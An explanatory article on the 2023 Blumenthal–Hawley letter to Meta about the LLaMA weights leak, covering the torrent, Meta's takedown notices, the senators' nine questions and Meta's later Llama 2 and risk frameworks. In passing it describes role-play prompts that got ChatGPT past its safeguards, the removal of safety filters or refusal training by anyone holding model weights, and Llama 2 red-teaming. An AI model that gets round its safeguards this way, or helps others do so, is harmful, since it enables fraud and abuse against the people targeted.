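# The Blumenthal–Hawley letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak (June 2023)

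## How LLaMA was released and leaked, and who wrote to Meta

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, about the leak of LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI). Meta had offered this family of language models to approved researchers in February, and within a week anyone could download it from a file-sharing network. The senators argued that Meta should have seen the leak coming, and asked how it had judged the risk of the release, what it had done since the leak and what it would do differently. Hawley's office published the full text of the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators' questions were part of a dispute that still divides AI developers and governments over whether a company that has built a capable model should let other people have a copy of it.

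### Weights, access and base models

A language model consists of some code and a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. In training, a computer works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or part of a word), and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens a little more likely. The code is fairly short and follows published designs. Nearly everything the model can do comes from the weights, which are the expensive part to produce. In *LLaMA*, Meta's paper on the models, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported that training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised Nvidia chips. Copying the weights is easy by comparison. At two bytes each, that version's 65.2 billion weights take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

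In early 2023, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models private and let the public use them only through consumer products or an API, as Vice noted in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's output. Because the customer never receives the weights, the developer can log requests, block some of them, suspend an account, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one.

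None of this works once somebody else holds the weights. That person can run the model on a private machine, where the developer cannot see how it is used, and can train it further on new examples. This further training, called fine-tuning, costs a small fraction of the original training and can change the model's behaviour considerably. The developer also cannot recall the file. A gated release is a compromise in which the developer gives the weights only to applicants it approves, under a licence that limits what they may do. After the download, compliance depends on the recipient's good faith and fear of being caught.

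LLaMA was also a base model, meaning that Meta had trained it only to continue text. ChatGPT, the language model most people thought of in 2023, was chat-tuned, meaning that OpenAI had further trained a base model to answer questions and decline some requests. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, explained the difference to a journalist at the time by calling LLaMA a "completion engine", like the autocomplete in an email program but far more advanced. To learn about relativity from it, a user would type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence, rather than ask what the theory is.

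People who treated LLaMA as a chatbot got odd results. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes an early user who asked about the meaning of life. The model began with happiness and living in the moment, then drifted into "I'm not really a party girl". This is roughly what one would expect from a system trained to produce plausible web text. A base model also has had no training to refuse anything, which matters more for the argument about misuse.

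### The release of 24 February 2023

Meta described LLaMA and the terms of its release in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), a post on its website dated 24 February. The model came in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The two smaller versions were trained on a trillion tokens each and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Touvron and colleagues reported that all the training data came from publicly available sources. About two thirds came from CommonCrawl, a collection of web pages, and the rest from other web text, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer sites.

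LLaMA was unusually capable for its size. Researchers had tended to get better models by making them bigger. Meta's team instead trained fairly small models on much more text than was usual, reasoning that a small model takes more computing to train to a given standard but less each time someone uses it. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics processor. The 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described, though it trailed them by a few percent on a broad test of academic knowledge. Other developers had already released large models publicly, but Meta's team judged that none could compete with those from Google and DeepMind. The weights Meta was about to send out were therefore better than anything the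 public could then download, and small enough to be useful to people without a data centre.

Meta wrote in its post that few researchers could study large models because training and running them took so many resources, and that this held back work on known faults such as bias, toxic output and the generation of misinformation. Smaller models, it said, would let more people take part. But "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", Meta would release the weights under a non-commercial licence for research and decide on access case by case. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories could apply. Meta also described this as "publicly releasing" LLaMA, although only the code that runs the model was public in the ordinary sense.

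According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta emailed those it approved links to paste into a short download script. Meta did not state in the announcement how many people it approved or how closely it looked at them, and the senators later asked about both. Approved researchers received ordinary files, which they could copy like any others.

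### The leak

LLaMA leaked about a week after its restricted release, though accounts of the date differ by a day. Analytics India Magazine reported that a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous message forum, at around 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, dated the post to Friday, 3 March, as do many later accounts. The Thursday date is very probably right for the first upload, because by 23:05 Greenwich time on 2 March somebody was already asking Meta to put the torrent on its own web page. Word spread widely on Friday.

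A torrent is a small file or link that lets people download a large file from one another through the BitTorrent network. Each downloader passes pieces on to others, so no central server holds the file and no single company can delete it. Analytics India Magazine described the first upload as containing the 7- and 65-billion-parameter versions, while *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as the entire package. The difference hardly matters, because all four sizes were soon in circulation. The Verge reported in *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* that a researcher had compared the leaked weights with the official ones and found that they matched.

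The request to Meta was a pull request on GitHub, the site where the company had published LLaMA's code. Any GitHub user can open a pull request to propose a change to someone else's project, and the owner may accept or ignore it. This one was titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and put the torrent link beside the link to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the application process. On 4 March another user proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models for download. Meta had still not responded to the torrent request by 25 March, according to Wikipedia's article *LLaMA* as it stood in May 2023.

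Whoever made the torrent had also carelessly included the personal download link that Meta had emailed to the leaker, and Presser found that it still worked. He told The Verge on 6 March that he had used it to download the weights directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, and had then told everyone else about it. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser began work on a replacement, and ninety minutes later he had a full copy on a commercial storage service that didn't charge for downloads, and a script to fetch the files.

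He thought the leaker was an approved outsider rather than a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its list of recipients. He inferred both from how the system appeared to work, although Analytics India Magazine also reported that the torrent contained an identifier unique to the leaker.

Over that first weekend, people also got LLaMA running on home computers. As Meta supplied it, the smallest model needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than a home computer has. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two or four reduces the memory needed with little loss of quality, and Analytics India Magazine reported that people using this kind of compression had LLaMA running on a single mid-range gaming card. One user ran the 7-billion-parameter version on a desktop processor without a graphics card, at several words a second. Presser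 found that much of the poor output people were complaining about came from the settings in Meta's sample code, which did nothing to discourage repetition. With those settings changed, he judged the model close to GPT-3.

### Takedown notices and a statement to the press

Meta's first known legal step was to ask for the removal of copies that users had posted on a hosting site, which the Wikipedia article dates to 6 March. Vice attributed the notice to GitHub's staff, while the Wikipedia article, citing the same Vice story, places the copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is more likely, because its chief executive, Clement Delangue, made the notice public, and the notice referred to "this published model", which suits a site for hosting models better than one for hosting code. Delangue also warned users against uploading the weights.

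The second step is easier to document because GitHub publishes the notices it receives. On 20 March OpSec Online, a contractor acting for Meta (2023), asked GitHub to remove "llama-dl", Presser's repository with the download script. It made the request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove material. The contractor stated that most of the copies other users had made of the repository infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub published the notice on 21 March.

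The action was smaller than these numbers make it look. The 403 repositories were one script and its duplicates, and the torrent kept running without them. No court considered whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights, which users on Meta's own GitHub page had begun to dispute in the first days of March. Under its takedown policy, GitHub leaves the investigation to the copyright owner and checks whether the notice is detailed enough to satisfy the statute.

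Meta said little to the press. A spokesperson told Vice that the company had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The spokesperson added that "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Meta gave CyberScoop the same lines. It did not deny the leak, but it would not tell The Verge whether the files were authentic or where they had come from. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that the company would not stop its open research practices.

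Chris Meserole, who directed an AI policy programme at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried for a better compromise but ended up in the worst possible position, with the model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. That is a fair description of March 2023, when researchers who respected the licence had to wait for Meta's approval, while anyone willing to ignore the licence could get the model without waiting.

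### The subcommittee and its inquiry

Congress began to take a serious interest in AI during the three months between the leak and the senators' letter. Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party. On 16 May 2023 they held a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Hendrix (2023) published a record of it, *Transcript*, the same day. The witnesses, none of them from Meta, were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the field's claims.

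Blumenthal opened by playing a recording that imitated his voice. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then said Congress had failed to act on social media in time and should not repeat the mistake with AI. His proposals included requiring AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Hawley wondered whether the technology would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew.

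Two of the witnesses proposed rules that would have treated a case like LLaMA's differently. Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for the development and release of models above some threshold of capability, and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses. If LLaMA had been above the threshold, Altman's scheme could in principle have given a regulator a say before Meta distributed the model. Montgomery's rules would have applied mainly to people who later put it to risky uses.

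Blumenthal described the hearing as "only the first" and said he and Hawley had agreed to hold more. The letter to Zuckerberg followed three weeks later, and the senators presented it as part of the subcommittee's work on AI. They asked nine numbered questions, several with sub-questions, and requested answers by 15 June, nine days after the letter's date.

That deadline had no legal force. Blumenthal and Hawley asked "respectfully", and Meta was free to decide how much to tell them. Members of Congress often send companies letters like this one, and a company that ignores them faces bad publicity and perhaps an awkward hearing. A subpoena, by contrast, is a formal order to testify or hand over documents, issued under a committee's authority. A recipient who defies it can face contempt proceedings or a court order to comply.

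## What the senators argued and asked

In their letter, written for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), Blumenthal and Hawley mostly argued that before distributing copies of a powerful model, a company should work out what will happen if they spread, and should let the public see that it has done so. As far as they could tell, Meta had done neither. They did not ask Meta to take LLaMA back, which was impossible by June, or propose a ban on models like it.

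### The case against the release

The senators began by conceding much of the case for open models. They wrote that outside researchers with the full model can test it, find its weaknesses and build safeguards in ways that closed systems such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard do not readily allow. They also accepted that open models help competition, because without them a few large technology firms could end up with most of the expertise. These arguments were close to Meta's own case for releasing LLaMA, and the senators wrote that many experts made them "compellingly".

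The senators contrasted this with the abuse of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other media. People had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released openly in 2022, to make violent and sexual pictures, including fake pornography of real people. They said that even ChatGPT, which OpenAI kept on its own servers, had helped people produce malware, phishing messages, financial fraud and obscene text about children.

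The senators' most important argument was that a company running its model on its own servers can still respond when it discovers such abuse, while released weights will always be available to people willing to commit crimes with them. They limited this claim to "this stage of technology's development". The argument is hard to dispute, and it holds even if LLaMA is not especially dangerous. Because a company can delay a release but cannot undo one, it has to do any careful thinking beforehand.

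The senators also argued that Meta had apparently done little to stop LLaMA from helping with dangerous or criminal tasks. They said Meta "should have known" that the model would spread widely, and so should have judged the release to researchers as though it were a release to everyone. They found no meaningful risk assessment in the paper and model card that Meta published with LLaMA, and concluded that Meta had given bad actors a powerful tool without much forethought.

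The senators complained that Meta had not published a risk assessment, though an honest one might have supported releasing the model. Christopher Manning, the director of the Stanford AI Lab, gave VentureBeat a short assessment in the week of the letter and said he did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. He said LLaMA could be used for disinformation or spam, but was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He also thought it was often better to regulate uses of a technology than its availability.

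### The nine questions

The senators wanted answers by 15 June. Their questions covered the following:

- Assessment and vetting (question 1). How had Meta estimated the likelihood and consequences of LLaMA reaching people it had not approved? How many researchers did it approve, and by what criteria? What safeguards against a leak did it use or consider, whom did it consult, and how did it weigh the risk against the benefit to safety research?
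- Action after the leak (question 2). What had Meta done to limit the damage and to track where LLaMA went, including its possible use in fraud and spam on Meta's own platforms? The senators asked for documents, such as takedown notices.
- Safeguards in training (question 3). What did Meta do during and after training to prevent responses useful for fraud, self-harm or cybercrime?
- Changed policy (question 4). Had Meta changed how it shares models and data, and what had it learned?
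- Alternatives (question 5). Had Meta considered giving researchers access through an API, or through a "sandbox", a restricted environment that Meta would run? When did it think full access was necessary?
- Thresholds (question 6). Did Meta have a policy on when to withhold a model from the public, based for instance on its skill at particular tasks or its number of parameters?
- Public documentation (question 7). How does Meta evaluate risks before a public release, and could it publish this in a form like OpenAI's system card for GPT-4?
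- User data (questions 8 and 9). Did Meta train LLaMA on anything from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp? When does it use personal data for AI research?

A group of mostly trustworthy researchers can still be very likely to leak a file if the group is large enough. Suppose that each approved researcher had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of passing the weights on, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* researchers would then be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 researchers and over 99% for 500. The senators did not know how many researchers Meta had approved or how it had chosen them, although Senator Josh Hawley's office said on the same day that the vetting appeared to have been minimal.

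The question about an API was a good one because not all research requires a model's weights. Researchers can measure how often a model produces false or offensive text just by sending it prompts, but they need much fuller access to study its internal workings or try a new way of training it. Meta gave the weights to every approved applicant, whichever kind of research they planned.

The two questions about user data have little to do with the leak. They fit the subcommittee's responsibility for privacy, and they may explain why the senators mentioned that Meta was under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The decree, a binding settlement over Facebook's handling of users' personal information, set no rules for releasing language models.

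Some readers took the questions as a threat. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" with an implied "or else". He worried that lawmakers would regulate open source without passing a law, by pressing companies that host or do business with open models. The senators did tell Meta that Congress was considering legislation, but nearly everything they asked for was information, most of which a company in Meta's position should already have had.

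### The evidence of abuse

The letter had six footnotes, and several of the sources in them do not quite support what the senators wrote.

The senators' clearest mistake is their claim that pornographic deepfakes of real people "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". Their footnote cites a Fast Company article whose headline gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. The figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the security company Deeptrace that counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. On the five deepfake pornography sites whose videos the survey analysed by gender, all the subjects were women, so the correct figure would have supported the senators' point about women more strongly.

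A bigger problem is that Deeptrace published its survey almost three years before Stable Diffusion came out. A researcher told IEEE Spectrum, in *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, that the videos it counted were mostly face swaps, in which software puts one person's face on another's body. The survey is good evidence that people use this sort of technology against women, but it cannot show what they did with Stable Diffusion.

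The senators based this on an article in The Verge from September 2022. An excerpt in Lifeboat Foundation's *Anyone can use this AI art generator* describes Stable Diffusion as free, easy to build on and less restrictive than its rivals, and quotes the head of Stability AI as having seen people "create amazingly hateful things". Later events also supported the point about control. Stability AI tried to block some of the worst content in a July 2023 update, but because of how it had released the model, anyone could remove those protections in a new application, as Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* noted.

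The Deeptrace survey contained an even better example of what the senators feared for LLaMA, but they did not use it. DeepNude was a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creators put it online on 23 June 2019 and withdrew it within days, after a critical article brought more traffic than their servers could handle. By then people had copies. Ajder and colleagues found that others kept repackaging the software and sharing it through code repositories and torrent sites, and that two new services were selling what they called an improved version.

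The senators' evidence on ChatGPT was weaker than their wording suggested. They wrote that people had misused it for malware, phishing and fraud, and cited *ChatGPT* (2023), a report from Europol, the European Union's police agency. According to eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*, the report drew on workshops in which experts tested how ChatGPT responded to potentially criminal requests. The source for the obscene content was a Vice reporter who got ChatGPT to write it by steering a role-play. These tests show that someone could get past OpenAI's safeguards, but they provide little evidence that criminals had done so.

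The ChatGPT examples also cut both ways. The senators' reasoning was that if people can abuse a model that OpenAI monitors, they can abuse an unmonitored one more easily. But a criminal who can already get a phishing email out of ChatGPT gains less from LLaMA. What matters for judging the release is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, and the senators did not try to estimate it. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write spam. (He also ran Together, a company that was building open models on a replica of LLaMA's training data, so he was not a neutral party.)

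The senators had a stronger case when they wrote that LLaMA was a large advance on earlier public models, though they were wrong about why. They mentioned its "size and sophistication", but BLOOM, an open model from 2022, was more than two and a half times as large. The advance was in quality. On a broad multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%, Touvron and colleagues reported 33.6% for GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model with 20 billion parameters, and 63.4% for the largest LLaMA.

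### Tinder and Alpaca

Only two of the examples involved people actually using LLaMA, and the first was about dating. The senators wrote that people had used the model to generate profiles and "automate conversations" on Tinder. But in the Vice article they cited, *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, users had to copy messages by hand. Alfredo Ortega, a security software engineer, had connected LLaMA to a chat server where users could paste in a conversation with a match and get a reply to copy back into Tinder. Ortega expected somebody to automate the process eventually. The bot had trouble flirting, and GPT-4 did the same job better in Vice's tests.

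The example shows that people outside Meta's control were experimenting with LLaMA, but it hardly shows that they were doing harm with it. The senators could have made a stronger case with other facts about the same bot, which Ortega called BasedGPT. According to Vice's *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot*, it produced a racial slur, and users asked it to rank ethnic groups.

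The second example was Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model. The senators wrote that Stanford took it down because of incorrect information and troubling responses. The headline they cited, Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*, also gives cost as a reason. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the researchers cited "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters".

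Leaving out the cost was careless, but it probably did not mislead anyone about the main point. Tatsunori Hashimoto, the professor who led the project, told The New York Times in May that his team took the demo down as it became more worried about misuse outside research. The article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, described screenshots in which the chatbot explained how to dispose of a dead body and supported Hitler's views. The colleague who had prompted these answers compared giving the public such technology to leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store".

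More interestingly, the senators did not mention that Stanford could take down the demo only because it ran on Stanford's servers. The code and training data stayed public, and anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could make another Alpaca. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost at under $600. The team paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained LLaMA on them for three hours, which would cost less than $100 on most rented machines. In a small blind comparison by the student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. These details would have given the senators a much better argument than the takedown did, because they show how little work it took to turn the leaked model into a usable assistant.

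### A letter from a son

In their one direct comparison of the two companies' models, the senators wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to "write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money", while LLaMA would write it. They also reported that LLaMA would give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They cited no source for these tests and did not say which version of LLaMA they meant or whether it was fine-tuned.

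The senators compared a chat-tuned product with LLaMA, a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests or even to follow them. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* quotes Meta's guidance, which told users to write prompts so that the answer they wanted was "the natural continuation". A user who wanted the son's letter would therefore have done better to type its first line than to ask for it. Comparing LLaMA with one of OpenAI's base models would have been a fairer test of Meta's care.

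Still, the comparison is unfair only as a judgment of the two companies. It makes no difference to someone who receives the scam letter whether the model failed to refuse because its developer was careless or because it was a base model. The senators were right that LLaMA had no such protection, and Meta's team knew how easily others could make it better at following instructions. In a brief experiment in their paper, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on instructions, which improved its ability to follow them and raised its score on the multiple-choice test from 63.4% to 68.9%.

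The senators seem to have missed that refusal training would have protected LLaMA much less than it protects ChatGPT, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Meta could have made casual misuse harder by releasing a model that declined to write fraudulent letters, but it could not have relied on this to stop a determined user.

### What Meta had written about risk

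In the letter's harshest sentence, the senators wrote that Meta, "stunningly", appeared "not to have even considered the ethical implication of its public release". They based this on the research paper and the model card.

Touvron and colleagues devoted a section of the paper to bias, toxicity and misinformation. They had the models complete about 100,000 prompts and used software to score each result for toxicity from 0 to 1. The largest model averaged 0.128, rising slightly to 0.141 when the prompt asked it to be polite and respectful. On a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to their opposites, it was a little less biased than GPT-3 on average but clearly more biased about religion. It answered 57% of deliberately tricky questions truthfully, compared with 28% for GPT-3. The team wrote that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

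These tests all measure what the model tends to produce when nobody is trying to misuse it, not how much it would help someone run a scam or write malware. The team mentioned only benefits of releasing LLaMA. It said researchers could use the models to work on robustness and bias, and others could avoid some carbon emissions because Meta had already done the training.

Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* includes a section titled "Ethical considerations", so the senators' sentence is false if it means that Meta had not written about ethics at all. Meta warned there that the model could produce misinformation and offensive content, and that nobody should use it to inform decisions about matters central to human life. It also stated in the card that LLaMA had not been trained with human feedback, and advised against building products on it without further work on the risks. This advice was meant for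 conscientious users, and Meta did not discuss what others might do with the model, how likely the weights were to leak, or what the company would do if they did.

The senators exaggerated, but the narrower complaint stands, because Meta had published only general remarks about harmful output and no assessment of a leak. Meta had clearly considered misuse to some extent, since it gave preventing misuse as a reason for the licence and the case-by-case approvals. It may also have done an assessment and kept it private. The senators allowed for this by writing "appears", and they asked about it in their first question.

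Stanford's Alpaca team had shown that such a discussion could be short. In a few paragraphs, Taori and colleagues considered whether publishing their method would help bad actors, described a content filter and a watermark in the demo's output, and admitted that people with the weights could get around both. They judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risks, and outsiders could see how they had reached that judgment, even if they disagreed with it.

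The senators compared Meta with OpenAI, whose documentation for ChatGPT and GPT-4 they called more extensive. That is fair for GPT-4's risks, since OpenAI had published a long system card on the dangers it had tested for, but not for documentation in general. Touvron and colleagues gave LLaMA's size, its design and the share of each source in its training data, none of which OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4.

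### Whether Meta wanted the model to spread

The senators also hinted that Meta did not much mind the leak. They wrote that Meta had described the release as a leak, while its chief AI scientist had stated that open models were key to its commercial success. They cited no source for either claim.

The scientist was Yann LeCun, and the remark is probably his comment in the May 2023 New York Times article: "The platform that will win will be the open one." The reporters added the explanation that this would help Meta's business by getting developers everywhere to build on its tools. LeCun himself argued that progress is faster in the open, and that people would not want every AI system under the control of "a couple of powerful American companies". The senators had made much the same point about competition earlier in their letter. Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it in March,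 but its known statements at the time referred only to attempts to get around the approval process.

The paraphrase of LeCun is loose but not absurd, since a company that expects the open platform to win has a commercial reason to be open. LeCun's remark does not show that Meta expected or wanted this leak, and he gave the interview almost three months after the release. The senators did not need to guess at Meta's motives, because Meta had sent ordinary, copyable files to a group of outsiders, and it took only one of them to put the files on a public network.

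## How Meta answered

Neither Meta nor the senators appear to have published a written reply to the letter. Meta may well have answered in private, as companies often do. When Blumenthal brought the letter up at a hearing on 25 July 2023, nearly six weeks after his deadline, he neither mentioned a reply nor complained about the lack of one. Outsiders therefore have to go by what Meta's executives told other people that summer and how the company released its later models.

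### The public case for openness

Zuckerberg declined to discuss the letter with VentureBeat, but the same week he told staff at a meeting that Meta was still committed to an "open science-based approach to AI research". He also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLaMA, or the language model underlying it, would be "the engine that powers" AI agents for small businesses and creators on Meta's apps. The following week, when the senators' answers were due, VentureBeat cited a report by the news site The Information that Meta was preparing the next version of LLaMA for commercial use. By then it was fairly clear that the letter had not made Meta more reluctant to share its models.

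Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and then Meta's president of global affairs, made the fuller argument in July. *Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation*, a Washington Post newsletter by Oremus and Nix, reported an interview in which he argued against keeping AI models "under lock and key" and against a special licensing regime. He considered the existential threats from very powerful AI distant and hypothetical. He said nobody thought that either the first or the second version of LLaMA was "even remotely knocking on the door" of the capabilities that might call for a licence.

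Clegg said that Meta "obviously" had not intended the whole of LLaMA to become public, but he counted the results in favour of openness. Developers had built a great many experimental tools with the model, which he thought should give people some confidence that outsiders would find things that big technology companies might not find on their own. In a Financial Times article quoted by National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*, he said that leaving such basic technology to a few large corporations was "not sustainable". According to Oremus and Nix, he wanted AI policy to rely on transparency, self-regulation and independent testing rather than government controls.

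The senators had already accepted the point about competition, and at the July hearing Hawley described control by "one or two or three corporations" as the true nightmare. (He also named Meta among the companies he distrusted.)

Clegg's position on licensing was well supported. Even Sam Altman had proposed licences only for the more capable models, and LLaMA was weaker than several models that companies were already selling access to. But Clegg's remarks about existential threats did not address the fraud, malware, harassment and obscene material that the senators had mostly written about. A model far short of superintelligence can still write a convincing scam letter. Clegg also seemed to accept that some future model might need special treatment, but he did not explain how Meta would recognise it.

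### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, and largely dropped the access restrictions that had failed to prevent the leak in March. People still had to fill in a form and accept a licence, but they no longer needed to be researchers. The licence allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

Meta also did much more to make the model safe, and wrote much more about it. It released base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and chat versions trained with human feedback. According to the accompanying paper, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, red-teamed the models, which means they deliberately tried to make them misbehave. At first, a tester could write 1.8 prompts an hour that drew a harmful answer from the smallest model. After several rounds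 of testing and retraining, that number fell to 0.45. Meta held back a fourth model, with 34 billion parameters, because its researchers had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. It also published a list of prohibited uses and a guide to responsible use for developers.

This was an improvement on the February release, but it did not address the senators' main argument. The base models in the same release had none of the safety training, and Meta could not recall Llama 2 any more than it could LLaMA.

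Clegg defended the release on BBC radio the next morning. Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune that he compared the models to giant "auto-fill tools" with no intelligence of their own. He also claimed that Meta's models were "safer than any of the other" open-source language models. This defence is more relevant than the one about superintelligence, but Clegg was comparing Meta's models with other open models, while the senators had compared LLaMA with ChatGPT.

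A week later, Blumenthal said that Meta had released the first version "with not much consideration of risk", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's published record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said the second version had "more documentation of its safety work", but that Meta's business decisions "may have been driving its agenda".

Both halves of this seem fair. Meta did have business reasons to share the model. Fortune (2026) judged that the Llama family gave Meta influence over the AI industry, while its rivals earned more by selling access to their models. But a company can release a model for commercial reasons and still test it properly, and Blumenthal did not point to any test that Meta had skipped.

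Four days before the hearing, Meta and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting the weights of unreleased ones. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". They applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, so they would not have covered Llama 2.

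### What is now known about the nine questions

It is now possible to answer roughly half of the senators' questions, using documents that Meta published later and evidence from a lawsuit.

Meta's biggest omission was in answering the first question, about how it judged the risk of a leak and chose which researchers got access. It does not seem to have published any estimate made before the release of how likely the weights were to leak. When it announced Llama 2, Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version, but it did not say how many it had approved. Many of the requests presumably arrived after the leak, so the figure does not show how many people had the files in the first week, but no company could vet that many applicants very carefully.

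The second question was about what Meta did afterwards. Its takedown notices are public, but it does not appear to have published anything about whether it looked for LLaMA in fraud and spam on its own platforms. Some of what the public learned about how people used the leaked model came from reporters. Oremus and Nix mentioned that the Post had found people using it for purposes including drug discovery and sexually explicit chatbots.

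Meta had already mostly answered the third question, about safeguards in training, in February, when it stated in the model card that LLaMA had no training from human feedback. The Llama 2 paper shows what safeguards the company was able to add in training when it tried.

The fourth question was whether Meta had changed its policies because of the leak. The senators probably hoped to hear that it would be more careful about who received its models. Judging by Llama 2, Meta decided to test its models more and restrict them less. It is harder to say whether the leak caused this. Access restrictions that stop only honest people have little value, but Meta had commercial reasons to remove them anyway.

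The senators' fifth question was why Meta gave researchers LLaMA's weights rather than access through an API. Meta has not publicly explained this choice. It was clearly capable of running an API, and in 2025 it opened one for its Llama models as a product for developers.

Meta's clearest answer was to the sixth question, on when it would withhold a model, though most of that answer came 20 months late. On 16 June 2023, the day after the senators' deadline, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, and said it would not release the model or its code because of the potential for misuse. Meta was already willing to withhold some models, but it had not published a rule for deciding which.

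It published one in February 2025, called the Frontier AI Framework. The framework dealt with catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models by how much they would help someone cause it:

- If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the listed attacks, Meta rated the risk "critical" and would stop development.
- If a model would help significantly but not decisively, Meta rated the risk "high" and would not release the model until it had reduced the risk.
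- Below that, Meta could release the model with suitable precautions.

The word "uniquely" limits the test to marginal risk, so a model would not count as critical merely because its answers were unpleasant. The thresholds did not cover the senators' other worries, such as self-harm and obscene text about children. Meta's April 2026 announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark*, refers to a successor called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also sets thresholds for deployment.

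Meta has published a good deal about how it evaluates risk before a release, in response to concerns like those in the seventh question. It described its safety policies for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In 2024 it argued to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, that officials should judge open models by their marginal risk. Later that year its researchers measured something close to this for Llama 3 by comparing how well volunteers carried out simulated cyberattacks with and without the model's help. The senators had looked for this type of assessment in LLaMA's documentation and had not found it.

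The last two questions were about user data. Touvron and colleagues had listed LLaMA's training sources, and Meta's own platforms were not among them. In the Llama 2 paper, Meta stated that the training text included no data from its products or services. In September 2023, however, Meta said it had trained the models behind its new AI features, including its consumer assistant, partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but not private ones. This partly answers the ninth question but does not cover all of Meta's AI research.

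A lawsuit has since revealed details about LLaMA's training data that the senators had not asked about. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta for training LLaMA on their books without permission. Meta had disclosed that it used Books3, a collection it classed as publicly available. Anyone could download Books3, but it consisted of pirated books. Evidence in the case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, showed that Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, partly by torrent, which was also how LLaMA spread.

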